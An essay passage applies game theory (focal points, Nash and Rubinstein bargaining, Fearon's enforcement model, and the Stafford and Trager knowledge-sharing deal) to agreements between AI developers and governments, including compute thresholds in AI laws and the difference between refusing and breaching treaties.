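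People go to the booth because each expects the other to go there and knows the other is reasoning in the same way. This makes the booth a focal point, even though it is no better for waiting than many other places. Which place is focal depends on what the people have in common. Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have converged on a different place.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the idea more carefully in 1994. They asked some participants to name something, such as a flower or a year, and asked others to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Those trying to match gave the same answer much more often, so they were not just saying the first thing that came to mind. Many later experiments have confirmed that people find focal points easily when they don't care which option they settle on (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020,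 *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*).

A focal point can also come from experience. In *The emergence of salience*, Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden had people play a series of similar but not identical matching games. At first the players did no better than chance. Gradually they learned to choose whatever resembled an earlier successful match, and eventually they matched about as often as people do when there is an obvious answer.

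### When the players want different things

Schelling also tried a coin game with unequal prizes. If both players choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2, and if both choose tails, the prizes are reversed. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 people in A's position and 15 of 22 in B's. If everyone had chosen the side with the larger prize for themselves, no pair would have matched and nobody would have won anything.

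Most of the B's were right to settle for less, because given what the A's did, a B could expect $1.45 from choosing heads and only 82 cents from choosing tails. But if we match every A with every B, the A's average $1.66 and the B's $1.25. Both would have averaged $1.25 by choosing at random, so almost all the gain from coordinating went to the A's, whom the convention happened to favour.

Later experimenters found people less willing to give way. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, offered players a choice between the Sears Tower in Chicago and a less famous skyscraper. When a match was worth the same to both players, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them would match 82% of the time. Crawford and colleagues then made a match worth $101 to one player and $100 to the other, with a different player getting the extra dollar at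 each building. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If that rate was the same in both roles, two players would match 52% of the time, close to the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

The instructions in their web appendix asked people only to imagine these prizes. But the same thing happened in games where players chose between options called X and Y, with X better for one player and Y for the other:

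| Prizes for matching | Share who chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by only ten cents, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than their partners did, as if each were deferring to the other. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. In both cases, they failed to coordinate more than half the time.

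Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with much smaller and much larger prizes. Larger prizes made people choose the obvious label more often when both players would get the same amount, but made no difference when the amounts differed. The huge stakes of an AI agreement therefore seem a poor reason to expect governments to converge on one.

Isoni, Sugden and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that a hint about who should take what can settle a mild conflict, though not a severe one. They put two valuable discs on a board, one nearer to each player, and let both players claim discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. With discs worth 6 and 5, players could expect to collect 65% of the money, compared with 49% when the layout gave no hint about who should take which. With discs worth 10 and 1, the hint made almost no difference (37% against 35%).

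In a further experiment, one player got 17 and the other 4 wherever they met. They still agreed more often than players in a pub game did. Disagreement about which outcome to choose is the main obstacle, and inequality matters less.

### From one dilemma to many agreements

Abram Demski's LessWrong essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, which introduced the pub game, argues that people who want to cooperate usually face this kind of problem. Like Skyrms, Demski starts from the point that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated and therefore resemble stag hunts. But a stag hunt has one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, while a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many, and they favour different players. Players who hold out for different equilibria may punish each other forever, so the repeated game resembles the pub game.

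This last step relies on the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than they could be sure of getting alone. They do this by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone departs from the pattern.

Demski shows how unfair such a pattern can be with the same payoffs as the cap game, where R is 2, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three, and that if he ever fails to cooperate, she will never cooperate again. If Bob complies, Alice gets 2, 2 and 3 over three rounds, an average of 2⅓, while Bob gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1⅓. If he doesn't, he gets about 1 per round for the rest of the game, so he does best to comply, and Alice has no reason to offer him more.

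This arrangement is an equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal because any change that helped Bob would hurt Alice, but neither property makes it fair. Alice could get even more by cooperating only slightly more than half the time, which would give her nearly 2.5 and leave Bob with barely more than 1. She can't go below half, because Bob would then do better by defecting.

Unfair patterns are somewhat harder to sustain than fair ones. Equal cooperation needs at least a 50% chance of another round, as in Skyrms's example. If Alice defects in every third round, Bob is most tempted to cheat in the round just before she does, and the chance of another round has to be at least about 83% to deter him. Someone who expects to deal with the other side for a long time is therefore easier to exploit.

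Now suppose Bob makes the same demand of Alice. If both carry out their threats, each gets 1 per round, less than even the exploited player gets in Demski's example.

Besides the folk theorem, the comparison relies on Demski's assumption that the players have a safe option, which gives them a modest payoff whatever the others do. The situation is then like a hunt with several stags, where everyone must go after the same stag to catch it, but anyone can settle for a hare.

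### How far the argument goes

The reader mentioned earlier, who tried Demski's claim on five textbook prisoner's dilemmas, accepted it for four, including doping in sport. For climate negotiation, the reader pointed to a late change to the coal wording at the Glasgow talks, which favoured some countries over others for the same total cut in emissions.

Four out of five is a good score, but one person's reading of five famous examples can't show what is true of most cases. The exception, advertising, may be the most relevant to AI companies, because antitrust law also limits what they can say to each other.

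Another reader objected that every human game has a last possible round, since people die, and that rational players would therefore defect throughout. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players don't know which round will be the last. She added that even if they do know, a player who cooperates in a long game does only slightly worse than one who plays the best reply. That answers the objection for most dealings between companies, but less well for a company that believes its next model will win the race outright, since it would regard the present round as the last.

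### Why AI laws use round numbers

AI laws already use focal points when they set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 of 2025, a safety law for the most advanced models, also uses 10²⁶.

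Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 7 × 10²⁵ would have been just as easy to defend, but anyone who proposed it would have had to explain the seven, and others would have wanted six or eight. Schelling noticed the same preference for round numbers in ordinary bargaining. A car salesman who gives his lowest price as $2,507.63 invites the buyer to ask for $7.63 off. When governments were deciding how much each would contribute to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1% of gross national product, which was both the simplest proposal and the one the United States preferred.

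Precedent also helped. California's legislature had used 10²⁶ in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but by then the number was familiar. Schelling observed that negotiators often reuse the terms of an earlier deal even when it has no logical bearing on the new one, and Alberti and colleagues found much the same habit in lab experiments.

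The thresholds also had practical advantages. Before training begins, a developer can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they will run, and an inspector can check the estimate. In October 2023 no publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations, so few companies had an immediate reason to oppose that threshold.

The number of operations is still not a good measure of danger. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years and four months a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model using 10²⁵ operations. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model rivalled leading American models on many tests. The size of the model and its training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

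Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. And a small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. The American order set a separate threshold for such models at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

European legislators allowed for some of these problems. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can move the threshold or add models that fall below it, and a company can argue that a model above it is not a systemic risk. A round number works reasonably well as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, but badly if people start to treat it as the boundary between safe and dangerous AI.

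Roundness also can't settle the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, because the two numbers are equally round. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would like everyone to adopt 10²⁶, and somebody more worried about the model would prefer 10²⁵.

### A ban, a pace limit or a testing duty

Choosing among whole agreements is harder. Three candidates are a ban on developing superintelligence, a limit on how fast developers may advance, and a duty to test each new model before using it. The payoffs below are invented for two developers, one ahead and one behind. If they can't agree on an option, both get 0.

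| Agreement | Developer ahead | Developer behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 3 | 6 |
| Pace limit | 6 | 3 |
| Testing duty | 4 | 4 |

A ban removes a prize that the leading developer was more likely to win, while the trailing developer can still catch up in the kinds of AI that remain legal. A pace limit that holds both to the same rate of progress preserves the gap between them. A shared ceiling that rises over time would instead let the trailing developer catch up to the ceiling, so two proposals called "pacing" could favor different developers. A testing duty lets both continue. The fixed cost of testing weighs more on the smaller company, but the leader reaches new dangers first and has to work out how to test for them.

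Other people would rank the options differently. A country with no leading developer gives up little under a ban, while a patient hoping for new medicines may give up a lot. Someone who thinks tests can't reliably detect a dangerous model would rank the testing duty last and might turn it down in the hope of something stronger.

Laboratory games with this structure suggest that the testing duty has an advantage. According to Isoni and colleagues, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave players from the United States and India three options. One favored the first player, one favored the second, and one paid both the same middling amount. With no other hint, players chose the equal option most often. When the experimenters made one of the unequal options stand out, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the hint, so negotiators from different countries may not find the same option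 obvious.

Those players could not talk, but in another experiment pairs had 90 seconds to make claims and counterclaims on a shared screen. They cared most about leaving no money unclaimed, then about keeping the shares as equal as possible. The layout of the board affected only who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. On the invented figures, players like these might reject the testing duty, which is worth 8 in total, because a ban and a pace limit are each worth 9, and they would then need another way to choose between those two.

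Schelling's tax problem suggests what might make one agreement stand out. He asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax of $25 without talking. Most chose $10 and $15. One could argue for taxing the richer person at a higher rate, but no particular higher rate was obvious, so most people divided the tax in proportion to income. A pace limit has the same weakness, because it needs a number and no rate of progress stands out. A ban has an obvious number, zero, though its supporters still have to define what counts as superintelligence. A testing duty has a precedent, because the EU already imposes one.

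These agreements, unlike evenings at two pubs, can be combined or adopted in sequence, as in Amodei's plan, which starts with outside evaluators. But the order may matter because, as Demski points out, one Pareto improvement can block another. If the developers in the table adopt a pace limit first, the one ahead will refuse to trade its 6 for the 3 it would get from a ban. If they adopt a ban first, the other will refuse a pace limit for the same reason. A party that accepts every improvement on the present situation can therefore end up with a poor deal, but rejecting every unequal improvement may leave it with nothing.

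### Bad rules and first proposals

A group can also converge on an outcome that is worse for everyone. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) imagines two islands where people play the same stag hunt in pairs every day. On one island people expect friendliness and get 50 each, and on the other they expect aggression and get 20 each. Like Skyrms's hare hunters, the people on the second island cannot do better by changing their behavior individually.

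Myerson concludes that only a leader the islanders accept can change what they all expect. The leader must also choose a plan that is an equilibrium, or people will drift away from it. A government can do this for the companies it regulates, for example by replacing a poor threshold with a better one on a fixed date. No one has such authority over both the United States and China.

When there is no accepted leader, the first person to speak may take the role. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same one of five letters, and neither knew what the letters were worth to the other. One player proposed R, his most valuable letter, and the organiser then forbade any more talk. R was worth $2 to the second player, for whom three other letters were worth more. Eight of the nine people in the second player's position still chose R, since any other letter would have been a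 guess.

An outsider's suggestion can work the same way. Schelling had people divide $16 between someone who had lost the money and someone who had found it. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder and left without waiting for a reply. All 15 people wrote down those figures.

Russell Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment on the pub game. When nobody could communicate, the players reached one player's favourite outcome about 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when that player chose first, even though the other didn't see the choice, and to 96% when that player could send a message and the other could not reply.

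In these games the other side could not answer, but AI companies and governments can, and they have more than one proposal to choose from. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence almost a year before Amodei proposed pacing, but being first did not make a ban the obvious choice. Schelling thought players chose the letter R because nothing contradicted the first offer, whereas Meta and President Trump contradicted Amodei's proposal within days.

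A first proposal may have more influence once it becomes a rule, because later negotiators start from it. Demski warns that when agreement has been hard to reach, people tend to treat every alternative as a threat to it, and he recommends leaving room to move to better solutions. Legislators could give an early rule an expiry date, but people might still return to it afterwards. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, but Californian law now uses its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

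## Bargaining over gains and over risk

Focal points matter most when people can't discuss their options or change them. Governments and companies can usually do both. They can raise or lower a limit, pay for a concession, or agree on who acts first. They then have a bargaining problem, in which many agreements would leave both sides better off but each side prefers different ones.

A leader and a follower in AI development, like the frontrunner and laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, might get 4 and 2 without a deal. If a deal gives them 12 to share, the surplus is 6. The leader gains from any share above 4 and the follower from any share above 2, so both gain if the leader gets between 4 and 10.

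### Nash's product rule

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that the two bargainers are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Instead of modelling their offers, he set out conditions that the result should meet:

- The bargainers don't settle on a deal if another deal would give both of them more.
- If the possible gains are the same for both, they gain the same amount.
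- A change in the scale of one side's payoffs, such as doubling them all, doesn't change the deal.
- If they would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The bargainers choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over no deal.

| Leader gets | Follower gets | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Product |
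|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Under the rule, the two sides get 7 and 5. They split the surplus equally, not the total, so the leader keeps its advantage of 2. Nash found that bargainers gain equally whenever they can pay each other in money that both value in the same way.

The sum of the gains can't be used to choose a split, because it is 6 however the two sides divide the 12. The product of the gains rises when one side's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. At 8 and 4, the follower's gain is half the leader's, so a small shift to the follower raises its gain by twice the percentage that the leader's falls. At 7 and 5 the percentages are equal, so shifting more would not raise the product. Doubling all of one side's payoffs leaves the percentages unchanged, which is useful because different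 parties' payoffs have no common scale.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that each side gains exactly 1 from the deal with the highest product of gains. No deal's gains can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first would have a higher product. All the real deals therefore fit in a longer, symmetrical list of deals whose gains add up to 2 or less. The first two conditions select a gain of 1 each from the longer list, so by the last condition the bargainers should choose the same deal from the real list.

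In Nash's example, two men barter without money. One gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 on his scale and the other man gains 5 on his, and no other swap makes the product of their gains higher. Each man's scale is arbitrary, so comparing 12 with 5 doesn't show who did better.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The condition about shorter lists is the most disputed. Suppose the follower has too few data centres to use more than 6 of the 12. The 7 and 5 split is still possible, so Nash's rule still selects it, even though the follower could now gain at most 4 while the leader could still gain 6.

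Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the condition about shorter lists with one about improvements leads to a different unique solution. Under the new condition, if the leader's best possible result stays the same but the follower can now get at least as much as before for any given payoff to the leader, the follower should not end up with less.

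Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the original example both could gain up to 6, so each gets half of that and the split is again 7 and 5. When the follower can use only 6, each side gets 60% of its largest possible gain, which is 3.6 for the leader and 2.4 for the follower, so the split is 7.6 and 4.4.

The follower might object to losing 0.6 because of options nobody would have chosen. But Nash's rule can also leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose the two sides can gain 7.5 each, or either side can gain 10 while the other gains nothing, or they can hold a lottery between these deals. Nash's rule gives them 7.5 each. If a new deal then lets the leader gain 10 and the follower 7, Nash's rule selects it, because 10 × 7 is more than 7.5 × 7.5, and the follower loses 0.5. With the new deal available, Kalai and Smorodinsky's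 rule would give each side an expected gain of about 7.7.

### Offers and counteroffers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the negotiation itself. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal. This can continue indefinitely, but both sides have a reason to agree because delay leaves them worse off.

Suppose each rejected offer destroys 10% of the surplus, and the leader proposes first. If the follower rejects, it becomes the proposer, with 90% of the surplus left. Let x be the share a proposer can keep. The leader has to offer the follower 0.9x, since the follower could get that by waiting one round. So x = 1 − 0.9x, which makes x about 53%. The leader gets 7.16 and the follower 4.84, and the follower accepts immediately.

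The advantage of proposing first shrinks when each rejection destroys less of the surplus. The split is 8 and 4 if a rejection destroys half the surplus, but 7.02 and 4.98 if it destroys 1%. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the split approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down.

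The more patient side gets more of the surplus. If the two sides exchange offers quickly and the follower's gains lose value twice as fast as the leader's, the leader gets two thirds of the surplus, and the split is 8 and 4. A company that is running out of money, or a president who wants a treaty before an election, is therefore in a weaker position than a patient rival.

Rubinstein also considered bargainers who each lose a fixed amount per round. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other, it gets the whole surplus, which here would mean 10 and 2. This sensitivity to a small difference is a reason not to treat any of these splits as a precise prediction.

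Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a simpler explanation for equal splits. The side with the larger share loses more if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough. With shares of 8 and 4, the leader would lose 4 in a breakdown and the follower only 2.

### A better alternative or a threat

All these rules start from the no-deal point, so changing that point changes the split. Suppose the leader finds a safer way to continue alone, which raises its no-deal payoff from 4 to 6. The surplus falls to 4, each side gains 2, and the Nash split becomes 8 and 4.

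Now suppose the leader still gets 4 without a deal but can credibly threaten to sabotage the follower's data centres if talks fail, which would cut the follower's no-deal payoff from 2 to 0. The surplus becomes 8, each side gains 4, and the split is again 8 and 4.

The leader has a better alternative in one case and a threat in the other. If talks failed, the two sides would have a total of 8 with the better alternative but only 4 after the sabotage. The threat also makes the deal look better for the follower than it is. Because the sabotage would leave the follower with less if talks failed, its gain from an agreement rises from 3 to 4, even though it ends up with 4 instead of 5. A deal that leaves both sides better off than no deal may therefore still be unfair.

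A threat improves the leader's split only if carrying it out would hurt the follower more than the leader. If the sabotage lowered the leader's payoff by 1, the no-deal point would be 3 and 0, and the split would be 7.5 and 4.5. If it lowered the leader's payoff by 2, the split would return to 7 and 5. Any such loss also makes the threat less credible, because once talks have failed, the leader does better by not carrying it out.

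One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask what the leader would do without a negotiation. A government that refuses to export chips because it fears their military use would refuse anyway, so the restriction is part of the ordinary no-deal point. If it adds restrictions only to get better terms, it is making a threat.

Nash's first paper covers only situations in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. This excludes threats, and it also excludes most AI races, since a leader that races may endanger the follower without its consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) extended the theory to two-person games in general, using a set of conditions and a model of the negotiation. In the version he published in 1953, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail.

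A better alternative doesn't always help either. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised treating whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as its no-deal payoff. Suppose the leader gets 4 while talks continue and could get 6 by ending them. The leader already expects 7 from the deal, so the follower has no reason to believe it would leave, and the split stays at 7 and 5. If leaving were worth 8, the follower would have to offer 8. They report that this prediction did well in their experiment compared with the conventional one. An alternative available during the talks therefore helps a party more than one it can take only by ending them.

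### Dividing risk

So far the 12 has been certain. Suppose instead that the deal leaves the follower with a 20% chance of losing 20. Perhaps it has to shut down its largest data centres first, and could never catch up if the leader then broke the agreement. The expected loss is 4, so the follower's 5 is worth only 1. It would get 2 without a deal, so it should refuse.

| | Leader | Follower before risk | Follower after risk | Total after risk |
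|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Deal at 7 and 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Deal at 5 and 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The follower has reason to refuse the 7 and 5 deal even though it raises the expected total from 6 to 8, because the leader would take all of the gain and the follower all of the risk. An observer who looked only at the total might call the refusal irrational. Both sides would accept a nominal 5 for the leader and 7 for the follower. That split looks generous to the follower, but each side's expected gain is exactly 1, the Nash split of the remaining surplus of 2. If the chance of the loss were above 30%, the expected loss would exceed the original surplus of 6, and no split would satisfy both sides.

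The two sides can also reduce the risk. If better inspection cut it from 20% to 10%, the surplus would rise from 2 to 4 and each side could gain 2. The leader should therefore be willing to help pay for safeguards that protect only the follower.

The leader and the follower may disagree about the risk. If the leader thinks the chance of the loss is 5%, it values the follower's nominal 5 at 4, so the follower's refusal looks greedy. But the leader can offer to cover the loss of 20. By its own estimate, this lowers its expected payoff by 1, to 6, and the follower gets 5 whatever happens. If the leader won't make the offer, it may be less confident than it claims, or it may doubt that it could pay.

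The same reasoning applies to who pauses first. Suppose the follower would expect to lose 4 by going first but the leader only 1, because the leader could give up a few weeks and still be ahead. If the leader goes first, the surplus is 5 instead of 2, and each side can gain 2.5 instead of 1. This supports proposals such as Lifland's that the United States pause before China does, as long as its lead is large enough that it would risk little by going first.

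**Who admits inspectors first** matters because inspection can expose secrets. Before 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The political scientist James Fearon reports in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that they were stuck on how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow and how inspectors would conduct them. The Soviets feared spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied any plan to spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The two countries settled for a more limited ban, which each could monitor without sending inspectors.

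AI negotiators could arrange for both sides to open similar sites on the same day. If one side has to go first, the side with less to hide could do so in return for some other concession.

**Who bears the harm of an accident** matters because a leader that develops AI quickly may endanger people in the follower's country. Making the leader liable shifts the loss to it and gives it a reason to prevent accidents. But liability does little for the follower if the accident is so large that the leader can't pay, or if nobody is left to compensate. For such risks, the follower needs lower risk or payment in advance.

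### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon argues that most international problems involve both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game such as the pub game, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two a problem is. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then have to enforce it even though each could gain by cheating.

A long future makes a deal easier to enforce, as in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, but harder to reach. Better terms are worth more when they last longer, so both sides have more reason to hold out.

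In Fearon's model, two states disagree about which of two deals is better, and each holds out until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discovers cheating stops cooperating for good. Both discount future payoffs at a yearly rate r, and it takes L years to detect cheating. A deal is enforceable if, for each state,

r × L ≤ ln((T−P)/(T−R)).

Suppose the leader insists on 8 and 4, the follower insists on 6 and 6, and all payoffs are now per year. Suppose also that either side could add 4 a year to its share by cheating until the other noticed. For the side with the worse terms, (T−P)/(T−R) is 6/4, whichever side that is. The results are as follows:

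| Discount rate | Longest detection time at which both deals are enforceable | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 10 years |

Suppose the discount rate is 10%. The follower could give in now and get 4 a year instead of 2, so it loses 2 a year by waiting. If the leader gives in first, the follower gets an extra 2 a year for good, which is worth 20 today. Waiting is worthwhile if the leader has at least a 10% chance per year of giving in. The leader faces the same choice. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate of 10% a year, so agreement takes five years on average. At a discount rate of 5%, the better terms are worth 40, and a 5% chance is enough to justify waiting.

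These figures are for equilibria in which neither side is certain to give in at the start. The model also has equilibria in which one side is. It does not allow the obvious compromise of 7 and 5. Fearon acknowledges that if the states could propose any split and knew each other's payoffs, they would usually agree immediately, as Rubinstein's bargainers do. Delay can still occur when each state is unsure how much the other would suffer without a deal, because waiting is then a convincing way for a state to show that it would suffer little.

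Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive, but he did not test his theory systematically, partly because it is hard to measure how much leaders discount the future. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that American leaders saw the arms race as a costly contest of endurance that they could win.

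Historians may also overestimate the importance of bargaining, because states that expect cheating may never begin serious talks. The negotiations that do take place will then mostly be about problems where enforcement seemed possible. Similarly, even if governments argue mainly about who gets what from AI, they may be avoiding talks on a stricter agreement because they expect cheating.

A treaty that permanently settled control of superintelligence would give both sides a strong reason to hold out for better terms. In the example, those terms would be worth 20 under a permanent agreement but only about 2 under a one-year agreement. A short agreement should therefore be easier to reach, unless both sides expect it to set the terms for later ones. But the race limits how long either side can hold out. Inspections also have to work within Gan's response window, the months in which discovering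 cheating is still useful.

### Power and the Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal agreements. In the running example, it is every way to divide the full 12. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that disputes over global communications were mainly about which point on this frontier to choose, and that relative power decided the choice. In his view, better information or institutions could not settle these disputes, because one side's gain was the other's loss.

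Krasner found that no international rules emerged for radio broadcasting or satellite observation of the earth, where states disagreed about basic principles and some were much more powerful than others. The strong states did as they pleased. States agreed on rules for telecommunications and for dividing the radio spectrum, where power was more evenly spread and they needed to coordinate. When new technologies changed who had power, states fought over those rules and rewrote them.

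Fearon rejects Krasner's choice between coordination and cheating, but his model supports Krasner's point about power. The state that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it is more likely to get the deal it prefers.

For AI, this suggests that a country with a large lead may see little need for common rules, and that a follower that catches up will want to renegotiate any rules it has accepted. Krasner's argument explains why weaker states accept lopsided terms, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair or that a state that rejects them opposes cooperation.

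### Paying for restraint with knowledge

A leader can make restraint worthwhile for a follower by sharing its discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They named the deal after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

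In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery, and any discovery might be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states.

Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower receives a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new systems.

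Whether this works can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race, because the follower poses little threat. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It requires high stakes. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap.

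The leader could pay the follower to stop, but the follower would eventually fall too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before then, the leader would anticipate that and stop paying even earlier, and the deal would unravel. A single large payment is no better, since the follower could take the money and race anyway. In the terms of the earlier example, shared knowledge keeps up the follower's no-deal payoff while the deal is in force, whereas cash lets it fall. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only cash works.

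The deal can hold without perfect monitoring. For some values of the model's parameters, the follower keeps the deal even if its research can't be observed, because cheating costs money and might cause an accident that reveals the cheating. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. But a leader that hasn't discovered anything for a while may have nothing to share, and the follower can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

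Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and the final treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The case also shows that refusing a first draft can lead to a better agreement. The objecting countries had leverage because several of them were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers needed their signatures.

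How much the technology contributed is uncertain. Some countries had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the treaty was meant to exchange technology for restraint. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that signing the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

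That danger could be worse with AI, because the methods that make a model more useful may also make a dangerous model easier to build. Negotiators would need a way to measure how much knowledge the leader had shared, a problem Stafford and Trager leave open.

The deal restrains only the follower while the leader continues developing transformative AI, and the model includes no risk that the leader will lose control of that AI. A follower that feared this, or feared the leader's dominance, might reasonably insist that both stop. Stafford and Trager themselves note that a total ban may be better for humanity in the most dangerous areas of research, and that a deal that suits the two states may harm everyone else.

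A leader could instead share AI's benefits and keep its methods secret, for example by letting the follower use its systems over the internet. This would reveal less, but the leader could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to race. In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. If rivals believed the promise, they would have less reason to race. But a company would owe the money only after it had won, when its rivals could no longer threaten to compete, so a court or government would have to be strong enough to collect it.

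## Refusing a deal, breaking a deal and free-riding

A country that thinks a deal offers it too little, or exposes it to too much danger, can refuse it. It can also sign and secretly carry on as before. In a game with only the options "cooperate" and "defect", both count as defection, but they affect the other side differently.

### Refusal and breach in the same race

Suppose the two countries in the RAND model face a shared cost of 3 and are considering a treaty that takes effect only if both sign. The second country is willing to sign and will keep its word.

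| What the first country does | First country gets | Second country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Refuses, after which both accelerate | 3 | 3 |
| Signs and secretly accelerates | 4.6 | 1.4 |

A refusal denies the second country a gain of 3, but leaves it as well off as if nobody had proposed a treaty. A breach leaves it with 1.4, which is 1.6 less than it would have had without a treaty. The payoffs in each of the last two rows add up to 6, so the breach only shifts 1.6 from the country that kept its word to the one that broke it.

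In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses only its pace of development, so the model can't distinguish refusing a deal from breaking one. In Gan's game, a country first accepts or refuses a deal and only later complies or cheats.

A country that wanted to exploit its rival would do better to sign than to refuse. Signing and cheating gets it 4.6 if the rival keeps its word and 3 if the rival cheats too, while refusing gets it 3 for certain. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma version, with a shared cost of 1. A country that refuses openly gives up its chance to exploit anyone, which is some evidence that it didn't intend to. Aumann's objection to promises, that a hare hunter also gains by making them, doesn't apply to a refusal. The evidence is weaker if signing would let inspectors in or if getting caught would ruin the country's reputation, because a country that planned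 to cheat would then also have reason to refuse.

### What the refuser does next

A country that refuses a treaty still has to choose its pace. If it holds back anyway and its rival accelerates, it gets 1.4 and the rival gets 4.6, which is more than the rival would get if both raced. If both hold back without a treaty, each gets 6, the same as with one. Equating refusal with racing therefore means predicting which pace the country will choose. Meta's dismissal of an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, for example, came with news that it had delayed one of its own models.

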